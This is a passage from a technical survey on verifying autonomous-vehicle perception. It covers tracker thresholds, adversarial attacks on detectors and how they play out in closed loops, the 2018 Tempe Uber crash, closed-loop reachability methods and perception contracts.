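A tracker waits before creating a track to filter out brief false alarms, and waits before deleting one to bridge short gaps in detection. For a camera with 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to create a track after 6 consecutive detections and delete it after 60 frames, or two seconds, without a match.

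### Why a certificate for one frame is not enough

Suppose a verifier cannot prove that the detector finds the stop sign in one frame, and the detector does miss it. If the system is already tracking the sign, the filter predicts its position for that frame and the car brakes as planned.

In the stop-sign example, the car's camera takes about 240 frames between the point where the sign becomes legible and the stop line. With the recommended thresholds, eight detections can be enough. Six consecutive detections before the 39-metre mark create the track, and two more at suitable times maintain it until the car stops, provided that their boxes match the predictions. The tracker therefore doesn't require a robustness proof for every frame. But the six detections have to be consecutive, and a proof has to cover every image that the camera might take at those moments.

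A certificate can also hold in every frame while the track is wrong. Suppose it guarantees that the measured distance to a stationary car is always within half a metre of the true distance. If the error drifts from half a metre too short to half a metre too long within a second, the car seems to move away at 1 metre per second. A filter cannot distinguish this drift from real motion, and extrapolating the car's position three seconds ahead for planning will add another 3 metres of error.

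Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, observed something similar in a system that tracks vehicles in aerial video. They used a testing tool to make its networks miss vehicles in one to four consecutive frames. Some tracks left the right vehicle and later returned to it. In one case, disturbing two frames moved the track further from its original path than disturbing those two and the next one. These are individual examples, so they give no failure rates, but they show that the number of faulty frames is a poor predictor of a track's error.

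### Sixty misses in a row

Jia and colleagues point out that an attacker who only hides an object from the detector has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker deletes it. They conclude that such an attack needs a success rate of over 98%, because 59 out of 60 is 98.3%.

Even 98% is less dangerous than it sounds. If the detector misses the object in each frame independently with probability 0.98, the probability of 60 misses in one run of 60 frames is

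0.98^60 ≈ 0.30.

A 90-frame sequence contains 31 overlapping 60-frame runs, but the probability of deletion is still only about 48%. At lower miss rates, the tracker hides almost every error, but this depends heavily on the deletion threshold. Jia and colleagues note that real systems often use smaller thresholds than the recommended one.

| Probability of a miss in each frame | 60 misses in a row | 6 misses in a row |
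|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 53% |
| 70% | 1 in 2 billion | 12% |

The calculation fails if the errors are correlated, as they usually are on the road. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes one miss is likely to cause the next. Take three detectors that each miss 98% of frames:

- If one detection arrives regularly every 50 frames, the tracker never deletes the object.
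- If the misses are independent, it deletes the object in 30% of 60-frame runs.
- If the detector misses every frame on 98% of approaches and none on the rest, it loses the object on 98% of approaches.

The same applies to much better detectors. With a miss rate of 10% and independent errors, 60 misses in a row would practically never happen. But if the misses all occur because low sun blinds the camera on one approach in ten, the tracker fails on each of those approaches. A parked lorry that hides the sign for two seconds also causes 60 misses in a row. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists severe occlusion among the remaining causes of tracking failure and notes that no estimator can recover information the sensors never received.

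The creation rule, by contrast, makes misses more harmful while an object is still new. If the detector finds the stop sign in half of all frames, independently, the misses would be harmless once the sign had a track. But creating the track requires six detections in a row, which takes 126 frames on average. The car reaches the 39-metre mark in fewer than 90 frames, so on about half of all approaches it would have no track in time to brake comfortably.

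### Errors that affect the matching

Jia and colleagues' main finding is that errors aimed at the matching step need far fewer frames. A misplaced box that still matches the track gives the track a false velocity. The track's predicted position then moves away from the real object, and correct boxes may no longer match it when they return. With the recommended thresholds, the old track can remain in the wrong place for two seconds, and the real object has no track for 0.2 seconds.

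In their tests, attacks needed errors of this kind in two or three consecutive frames on average, and with three frames the success rate was close to 100%. Attacks that only hid the object, for less than the full 60 frames, still succeeded in up to about 25% of cases, because the car sometimes turned during the gap and the returning box no longer matched.

The team ran the tests on 20 short driving videos, picked by hand from 100 random ones, and altered the images digitally. The rates may differ for printed patterns on real vehicles or for trackers that also compare objects' appearance. Still, the result shows why a proof that the detector never misses an object would not be enough. The tracker also needs accurate boxes, and the competition's YOLO property does not restrict their position.

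### Stop signs in a complete driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how detector errors affect the whole car, an issue central to the dispute over component verification. They printed stop signs with patterns from three published attacks, filmed them from a road at distances between 45 and 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found the signs in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then used these rates to randomly keep or drop the sign's true bounding box in each frame. A Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo and standard controllers used the remaining boxes to drive the simulated car.

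The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, and the others hid it in 5.2% to 53.3%. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs for each combination of attack, detector and speed (25, 30 or 35 mph). Wang and colleagues explain that the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, this distance is about 15 metres, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

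The 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the model, YOLOv2, could not detect even a clean sign.

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |

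Averaged in the same way, YOLOv2 misses the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack adds less than five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then designed attacks that took the whole system into account. These raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% on average across six combinations of detector and speed. At 35 mph, the braking distance is about 20 metres. With YOLOv5 at that speed, the new attack raised the share of frames between 20 and 25 metres in which the sign was hidden from 11.8% to 93.4%, and the car went from always stopping to never stopping in time. The average share over all distances rose much less, from 41.0% to 62.3%.

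Earlier attacks caused no violations in the main experiment, but this result depends on the test settings. The braking distances there imply a deceleration of about 6 m/s², twice the comfortable rate in the stop-sign example. When the team repeated the YOLOv5 test at 35 mph with a gentler 3.4 m/s², the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Baidu Apollo's tracking thresholds and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. A car that brakes gently has to recognise the sign from further away, where detection is weaker. An earlier attack on pedestrian detection also caused collisions in about 47% of runs.

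Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The results are also inconsistent. The comparison with the new attacks includes only cases in which the car always stopped for the clean sign, and it leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. But the first experiment reports no violations for the clean sign at any of these speeds.

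Injecting detections into a simulator has further limits. Because the software drops boxes independently within each distance range, it produces fewer long runs of misses than correlated errors would. It puts every box it keeps in exactly the right place, so the matching errors that Jia and colleagues studied cannot occur. The rates come from one phone camera on sunny days. Wang and colleagues say the effect on real vehicles remains unclear and leave tests of commercial systems to future work.

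### Later tests

Good detection scores do not guarantee safe driving either. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for detector errors that make a simulated car crash while keeping the detector's score as high as possible. The detections reached the planner through a Kalman-filter tracker, which deleted a track after one second without a match. They had first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical errors caused no collision in any of the five scenarios.

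In a left turn across traffic, the search still found a crash with one missed detection and 383 successful ones, whose boxes were off by 12 centimetres on average. In an overtaking scenario, two misses and an average position error of 21 centimetres were enough. Most of the errors the search found scored better than 99% of a strong detector's results on real recordings. Following another car was more robust, since a crash took at least 63 misses.

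Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so these failures are isolated. That suggests they are rare, but Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate their total probability. A worst-case proof must rule out even rare failures. A perception requirement that permits 12-centimetre errors and an occasional miss also permits this crash, so a proof that the requirement is met cannot establish that the left turn is safe.

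*Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four common trackers can compensate for attacks on the detector. The attack disturbed 300 consecutive frames on each of seven simulated maps, flooding the tracker with false boxes rather than hiding objects. With the detector YOLOv3, HOTA, a combined tracking score, fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. In the worst case, there were almost nine times as many errors as real objects.

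HOTA is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy, so it falls when detection gets worse, even if the tracker matches every real object correctly. The low scores therefore don't prove that the matching failed. Wu and colleagues did not connect the trackers to a planner. They found that applying a single disturbance to all frames mostly produced false detections of birds or chairs, which a system that tracks only vehicles would often discard. The study does show that the rule for creating tracks gives little protection against false boxes that persist from frame to frame.

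### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

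The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it restarted the prediction without the earlier positions. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
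| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this, and it detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Within these limits, a car at 44 mph needs to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach an obstacle to stop in time. The software then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false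 alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The tracking rule was only one of several causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking system.

The sensors detected her, so a proof that the system always detects some object at her position could have been true and would not have helped. A proof that the object's class stays constant would have been relevant only if it covered the whole approach rather than a norm ball around each frame. Uber's simpler remedy was to change the software so that it keeps an object's history when the class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four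 seconds before the original impact. That is Uber's own estimate, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping the history because the revision included other changes.

### Formal verification of trackers

Very few formal verification studies cover a neural detector together with its tracker. Huang, Zhou and colleagues describe their paper *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (2020) as the first work on this problem. An extended study, *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020), analyses the same aerial system that Sun and colleagues tested.

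The method relies on the tracker having only a finite number of detections to choose from in each frame. If an attacker hides the nearest one, the tracker takes the next one within the gate, or none. The method follows every possible choice to build a tree of all tracks that an attack could produce, then checks two properties. A track is robust if its total deviation from the original stays below a limit, and resilient if it has returned to the original by the end, however far it strayed in between. Checking either property is NP-complete.

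In one example, the attacker could disturb three frames of a 20-frame track. The smallest disturbance that broke the robustness limit had size 6.81, and the largest disturbance below that size that the tracker tolerated had size 3.10. The track recovered from a deviation of 30.51 in image coordinates, but not from one of 53.65.

These figures are weaker than a robustness proof. The program lists every track, but it uses attack algorithms to estimate how much disturbance each track requires. A better attack might hide the same vehicle with less disturbance, so 6.81 is not a proven minimum. The experiments also cover only single vehicles, tracks of at most 20 frames and attacks on a few consecutive frames.

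Much of the difficulty comes from matching boxes to tracks. When the matches are clear, an ordinary Kalman filter computes a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that do not depend on the measured values. A bound on the error of each box then gives a bound on the error of the track, as with image resizing. But even with one candidate box per frame, each frame can have a match or a miss, so 60 frames allow about 10^18 patterns. A verifier would have to rule out most of these patterns or handle many at once.

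The extended study also proposes a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when the filter's variance grows. The monitor catches a series of missed detections while the car is driving and requires no proof about the network. It does not catch a misplaced box that still matches the track, because such a box reduces the variance as much as a correct one does.

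## Verifying camera model, network and controller as one loop

The tracker's output reaches the brakes through the planner and the controller, and braking changes the next image. Closed-loop verification tries to prove a property of this cycle, such as "the car stops before the obstacle", for every starting state in a given set. Some of the best evidence that closed-loop verification is necessary comes from a system without a camera.

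### What the ACAS Xu properties left out

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gives new advice every second: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers stored the advice in a very large table, and researchers later trained 45 small networks to replace it. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft loses vertical separation from the other aircraft.

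In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published an early verifier, Reluplex, along with ten properties of these networks that became a standard benchmark. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. None covers how the aircraft moves afterwards, which network is used next or how far apart the two aircraft pass. Networks could satisfy all ten properties and still alternate between advising left and right turns until the aircraft collide.

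In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed an early prototype of these networks as a closed loop. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to the cells that could lead there. Where this failed to prove safety, they used smaller cells, until they found starting positions from which the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight on. These assumptions favoured the system, so the failures are unlikely to come from simplifications in the model, although they concern a prototype rather than the finished product.

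A closed-loop failure can also be caused by something other than the network, such as the pilot's response. The 2026 ARCH-COMP report by Sasaki and colleagues includes a related benchmark in which nine networks give vertical advice. An intruder flies 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, three tools prove that this requirement is met for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, the requirement is already violated at 22.5.

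At 25.5 feet per second and a distance of 129 feet, even the strongest permitted climb leaves only 99.5 feet after two seconds, so no advice could have prevented the violation. The ten seconds also end 15 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near miss. For these reasons, a closed-loop property needs as much scrutiny as the choice of ε.

### How the sets grow

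Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards in time:

1. Start with a set of states, such as distances between 30 and 30.6 metres and speeds between 12 and 12.3 metres per second.
2. Bound all the images that a camera model can produce from these states.
3. Bound the network's outputs for these images, and the resulting control commands.
4. Use the equations of motion to bound the next states.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time limit, or until every state in the set has reached the goal.

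If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the property holds for every starting state. For the proof to be sound, each set must contain every state that can occur, so it usually includes some unreachable states too. This over-approximation accumulates because each step starts from a set that is already too large.

Suppose an aircraft taxis at a distance of x metres from the centre line, and the controller halves this offset at every step:

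next x = x − 0.5x.

If x starts between −1 and 1, the true offset after ten steps is below one millimetre. But a simple verifier bounds the position and the correction separately, ignoring that the correction depends on the position. It adds a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 to a position between −1 and 1 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it extends 58 metres to either side of zero.

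Splitting the starting range into cells 10 centimetres wide delays the problem, but each cell still grows by half per step and is 5.8 metres wide after ten. Simplifying the formula to next x = 0.5x before computing any bounds works better. But in a real system, the formula covering several steps contains the camera model and the network once for every step, so it quickly grows very large. Verifiers can also work backwards from the unsafe states, as Bak and Tran did.

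In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the sources of the excess in four loops with simulated cameras. On average, the camera model and network together caused 67% to 78% of it, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the widest starting sets, the camera model and network caused 83% to 96%.

Their experiments also confirm that splitting cannot make up for loose bounds. In one test, where a controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart for 20 steps, simple intervals settled none of the starting states, even after more than 130,000 attempts on ever smaller cells. Linear bounds settled about 73% of them in the same time, with roughly 14,000 attempts.

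Choosing which variable to split raised this to 92%. For each variable, the method cuts the cell in half along that variable, simulates one run from the centre of each half and compares the controller's commands. It then splits the cell along the variable for which the commands differ most. This is often the cart's speed, which a single image does not show but which affects all later images.

### Closed-loop tools in 2026

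None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks includes images. Each controller takes at most 12 numbers as input and has at most a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, although one tool became much faster.

Some of these small systems are still difficult. In one benchmark, a quadrotor has to reach a certain height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulations look stable, but the sets CORA computes grow too large to prove the property, and no tool has solved it. The balancing pole is hard in this competition because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 passes through the loop. CORA proved the property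 only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its width.

Whether a controller passes verification can also depend on how often it updates its command. Three tools proved that a pendulum's controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models updates as continuous and found a violation with the same network. A proof may not apply to a deployed controller that updates at a different rate.

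### Modelling the camera

Verifying a system that includes a camera requires a function from the state to the image. The most transparent such function comes from geometry. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, modelled an ideal pinhole camera on a landing aircraft, with only the two edges of the runway in the image. Each pixel is 1 if an edge crosses it and 0 otherwise. They wrote this test as a small network with hand-chosen weights, using 68 neurons per pixel and edge, and placed it in front of the controller so that an ordinary network verifier could analyse both together. Such a network cannot exactly represent the division by distance in perspective, so they avoided the division by describing the aircraft's state through the positions of the runway's ends in the image.

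They then divided the states into 4,096 cells and calculated, for each cell, how far the command could differ from the one at the cell's centre before the aircraft could reach an unsafe region. A verifier checked that the command stays within this limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per cell, and they report that the controller is safe. However, the calculation covers only 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the property is that the aircraft avoids one particular region, not that it lands on the runway. They give running times only for 100 random cells and for the first 500. At the average rate, all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

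*Layers of simple shapes* allow more varied scenes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a scene into parts, such as the cart and the pole, and moves or rotates each part according to the state. DeepG, a tool earlier used to certify rotations of single photographs, computes linear bounds for each part, and the method combines these into bounds for the full image. This takes up to 26 seconds per time step for images of 100 by 100 pixels. The bounds are sound, but they loosen with every step. The experiments measure how tight the bounds are and do not prove a safety property.

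*Learned image generators* can imitate scenes that nobody can describe with formulas. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues modeled the camera on a taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images similar to those in a training set. The GAN takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that vary the image. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the GAN was too large to verify, so Katz's team trained a smaller network to imitate it. The proof therefore applies to the smaller network, which approximates a GAN trained to imitate a flight simulator's images.

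A GAN's random numbers have no physical meaning, which makes it hard to choose their range. Geng and colleagues remove them by using a *deterministic world model*, which produces exactly one image for each state. The resulting bounds are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, but part of this gain comes from leaving out variation that a real camera would record, such as the difference in an obstacle's appearance between noon and dusk.

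The *stochastic world model* of Akinwande and colleagues keeps the variation but ties it to the sun's angle above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. This seems better for a safety argument, because engineers can measure that angle but not a GAN's random numbers. The proof allows the sun to jump from the horizon to the zenith between two frames, which makes the result more conservative than necessary but still sound for the model.

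| Camera model | System | State variables | Image | Result | Assumed match with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (Santa Cruz and Shoukry) | Landing aircraft | 3 | 16 × 16, black or white | Reported safe, two seconds ahead | Ideal lens, no noise, only runway edges visible |
| GAN (Katz and colleagues) | Taxiing aircraft | 2 | 8 × 16, grey | Analysis of 128 × 128 cells with standard verifiers | The small generator covers the simulator's images |
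| Layers (Estornell and colleagues) | Pole on a cart, pendulum, two-link arm | 2 to 4 | Up to 100 × 100, colour | Sound bounds for several steps | The scene consists of parts that move as specified |
| Deterministic world model (Geng and colleagues) | Braking car and three control exercises | 2 to 4 | 96 × 96, grey | 44% to 99% of starting states settled | One image per state |
| Stochastic world model (Akinwande and colleagues) | Braking car | 2 | 32 × 32, colour | 82% of cells settled | Only the sun's height varies |

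### A complete result for emergency braking

The braking benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues is the closest to the stop-sign example. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second and has to stop before reaching it. A network estimates the distance from each image, and a second network turns this distance and the true speed into a brake command, 20 times a second. The benchmark divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

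An earlier method by Cai and colleagues left 38% of the cells unresolved for a GAN that produces grey images. The new procedure resolved every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in the other 3,464. It first searches for crashes by simulation, then computes forward bounds, splits cells, analyses several steps in one formula and finally works backwards from the crash. The backward analysis resolved 3,774 of the safe cells. The formula for several steps solves the taxiing example, but here it resolved only three of the cells left by earlier stages. The team does not yet know why.

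Most of the crashes provide little evidence about the camera or the networks. Full braking slows the car by 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By the same calculation, roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain starting states from which no controller could stop in time. Better perception or control might have helped in only about 150 of the 3,464 failures. The 6,536 proofs therefore cover nearly every cell for which a proof was possible.

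This took 1,043 hours on a fast graphics processor, for one obstacle and images of 32 by 32 pixels. After 550 hours on the colour version, which used the stochastic world model, the procedure had proved 4,677 cells safe, found crashes in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved. Almost all of the unresolved cells were still unanalysed, and the team estimates that the full run would take about 3,600 hours.

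To make the colour version manageable, they also replaced the benchmark's distance network with a simpler one. In a separate test, the procedure verified 120 cells in about ten hours with the simpler network, but only 10 cells with one of the original type and size. The original type estimated distance more accurately, however, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the simpler network. Engineers may therefore have to accept a less accurate network to get one they can verify.

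Another limitation is that the procedure computes its bounds in single-precision arithmetic, and the team does not claim that they are sound against rounding errors. The results are therefore slightly weaker than a strict proof, even within the modelled world.

### Replacing the camera and network with probabilities

The networks in these studies are small. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, has 24 layers and receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 labelled photographs instead of modelling its images, and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. They then replaced the camera and the network with these frequencies and used a standard tool to calculate the probability that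 the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

In the model, the aircraft's heading can be left, straight or right. When it is straight, the network recognises this 67.5% of the time. Multiplying the published probabilities gives an aircraft that starts straight on the centre line about a 1% chance of exceeding the 35-degree heading limit by the second command. Much of that risk comes from the model's coarseness, because two turns in the same direction exceed the limit.

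An advantage of the method is that the computation it needs does not depend on the size of the network or the image. It also shows the benefit of a runtime check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The check accepted 82% of the photographs, and heading accuracy rose from 70% on all photographs to 76% on the accepted ones.

However, the frequencies are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but could do so for only four steps within a two-hour limit. They assumed that the photographs were representative and that conditions did not change. The model also draws each step's error independently of the last, so it can understate the risk from correlated errors, as with missed detections in a tracker.

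### When the camera model is wrong

Like the single-image proofs over physical parameters, closed-loop proofs depend on the accuracy of the camera model. A mismatch between model and sensor can have serious consequences, as it did for a small racing car that used lidar. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers trained the car's controllers in simulation and verified that they were safe there. On a similar real track, the car crashed several times. Metallic surfaces deflected some of the laser beams, so the controller received readings of open space where there was a wall. When the researchers covered these surfaces, the number of crashes fell sharply.

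The image models above are too inaccurate for us to dismiss this concern. When Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with reference frames, the typical error per pixel was 47 brightness levels out of 255 for the grey GAN and 30 for their colour world model. Both errors are much larger than the changes of 2 or 8 levels allowed by the norm balls discussed earlier. The reference frames also came from the driving simulator rather than a real camera.

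Large pixel errors may be harmless if they do not affect the controller. Geng and colleagues therefore train their model to reproduce the controller's response as well as the image. In their braking test, the brake command differs by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strongest brakes in the test, this changes the deceleration by about 0.25 metres per second squared. If the error always had the same sign, the car's position would be off by half a metre after two seconds. That would often be acceptable, because the property allows the car to stop anywhere in a 3.5-metre zone. However, 0.025 is an average, and a proof needs the largest possible error.

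If engineers had a guaranteed limit e on the error at each step, they could add it to the verifier's bounds. Whether the proof would still hold depends on whether the loop shrinks or enlarges deviations. In the taxiing example, the controller halves every deviation, so errors of up to e metres per step never add up to more than 2e. If a loop enlarges deviations by 10% per step, the same errors can add up to about 57e after 20 steps.

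Waite and colleagues improve an ideal lidar model by training a second model on recordings from the car to predict which beams will be deflected. They judge the result by its effect on the car's commands, because differences in raw measurements can be misleading. After adding a component that repairs faulty readings, they verified the car under the predicted noise. Their proof does not include a statistical limit on the remaining error, which they leave to future work, and Geng and colleagues plan something similar. Akinwande and colleagues also have no formal guarantee that links their model to a camera.

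Counterexamples depend less on the camera model than proofs do. If the verifier finds a starting state from which the car crashes, engineers can repeat the run in a better simulator or on a test track, and a crash there is evidence of a fault even if the original images were unrealistic. When the verifier has proved a cell safe, a repeat run checks only one of the cell's starting states under one set of conditions. Engineers can avoid modelling images altogether by bounding the error in the network's distance estimate and verifying the rest of the loop for every error within that bound.

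## Contracts between perception and control

A bound on the perception error, called a perception contract, splits the proof about the loop into two parts. Control engineers prove that the vehicle stays safe for every error within the bound, and perception engineers show that the error stays within it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the first part assumes the bound that the second must guarantee.

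Perception has to meet the contract only in states that the vehicle can reach, and the controller keeps the vehicle in those states only if perception meets the contract. This is not circular, because the argument works one step at a time. If the vehicle is in a safe state and the error is within the bound, the next state is also safe, and perception then has to meet the bound there.

### Keeping a car in its lane

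Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the left. At each step, the network reports x + e, where e is its error, and the controller steers back by a fraction k of the reported offset:

x′ = x − k(x + e) = (1 − k)x − ke, with k between 0 and 1.

If the error never exceeds ē in either direction, then

|x′| ≤ (1 − k)|x| + kē.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of |x| and ē, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. A car that starts within 0.5 metres of the centre therefore stays there as long as ē is at most 0.5. After n steps,

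|xₙ| ≤ ē + (1 − k)ⁿ(|x₀| − ē),

and the last term shrinks towards zero, which leaves an eventual offset of at most ē. With ē = 0.3, k = 0.5 and a start at 0.5 metres, the bound falls to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.325 metres in the first three steps. If the car has 0.5 metres of room on each side, a perception error of 0.3 metres is acceptable, with 0.2 metres to spare.

No smaller bound would be correct. If the network's position estimate is always 0.3 metres too far to the right, the car settles 0.3 metres left of the centre, whatever the value of k.

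### Late, missing and wrong estimates

The derivation assumes a fresh estimate at every step. If the controller acts on an old one, it keeps correcting after the car has reached the centre, and the car overshoots. The table shows the largest eventual offset for ē = 0.3 metres under the worst pattern of errors.

| Age of the estimate | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
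| 1 step | 0.30 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 steps | 0.40 m | 1.95 m |
| 3 steps | 0.65 m | No limit |

With k = 0.5, a delay of one step leaves no margin, and a delay of three steps makes the oscillations grow even if perception is perfect. A contract must therefore limit both the age and the error of each estimate.

The effect of a dropped frame depends on what the software does without an estimate. Suppose it repeats the last command. A car 0.3 metres left of the centre with an error of 0.3 metres moves 0.3 metres to the right. Making this move once is harmless, but after two repeats the car is 0.6 metres right of the centre and out of its lane. If the software instead stops correcting, the formula gives x′ = x, but a real car keeps moving in the direction it points. At 50 km/h and 2 degrees off course, it uses up the spare 0.2 metres in 0.41 seconds, or about 12 frames.

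An error beyond the bound voids the guarantee but does not necessarily cause an accident. With k = 0.5, a car 0.3 metres off centre stays within its 0.5-metre limit after a single error of 0.7 metres, and the proof applies again once errors return to within the bound. A lasting error of 0.6 metres in the unfavourable direction takes the same car out of its lane in two steps.

### Deriving the contract from the controller

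A single bound for all positions is stricter than necessary. With k = 0.5, a car in the centre can tolerate an error of 1 metre in either direction for one step. A car 0.5 metres left of the centre can tolerate an error of 1.5 metres to the left but only 0.5 metres to the right, because the network must not report that the car is right of the centre.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, define a contract in this way, as a set of permitted pairs of true values and estimates. A pair is permitted only if the controller, acting on the estimate, keeps the vehicle in states from which its safety proof still holds. They prove that the complete system is safe under three conditions:

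- The controller is safe with perfect perception in a model of the environment.
- The model includes everything that the real environment can do.
- Perception produces only permitted pairs in every state that the system can reach.

One could compute the largest set of permitted pairs from the controller alone, and any network meeting this assumption would be safe. Păsăreanu and other colleagues published a method for generating assumptions in 2023. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) count it among the contract-based approaches in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. Astorga and colleagues point out that the largest set may be too complicated to write as a usable formula, so they look for a simpler contract that includes the errors the network makes on a set of labelled images. A learning program proposes a decision tree, and a verification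 program checks whether the tree permits only safe pairs. If it doesn't, the verification program returns a counterexample and the learning program tries again.

Astorga and colleagues applied this method to a lane-keeping electric vehicle and to a robot that drives between rows of crops, and report that the contracts also fitted test images recorded while the vehicles drove. People can interpret the resulting formulas. For example, one branch requires the sum of the true and estimated headings to be below 0.132 wherever a sum of four quantities is below 0.163. But the researchers doubt that people could easily write such contracts by hand, because it is hard to predict which errors a network makes in each region.

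An earlier method produces simpler contracts for the same two vehicles. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, studied a simulated car that uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels. The car must stay within 2 metres of the lane centre. They divided all positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and all headings within 15 degrees into up to 160 cells. In each cell, they took four steps:

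1. Fit a linear formula for the network's average estimate, given the true position and heading. This captures any bias.
2. Use an optimiser to find the estimate closest to this average that would make the controller violate the safety condition.
3. Permit every estimate that is closer than that one.
4. Measure the share of images for which the network's estimate is permitted.

The software verifier CBMC then confirmed that the controller's C code meets the safety condition for every permitted estimate. Computing the contract for 160 cells took about 20 minutes.

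In some cells, the network's estimates were permitted for over 90% of images, but for almost none when the car was in the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead. This happened because the safety condition required the car's deviation never to grow, and any error moves a perfectly centred car away from the centre. In the scalar example, the offset is certain not to grow only when |x| is at least ē. Astorga and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the deviation to shrink only when the car is far enough from the centre.

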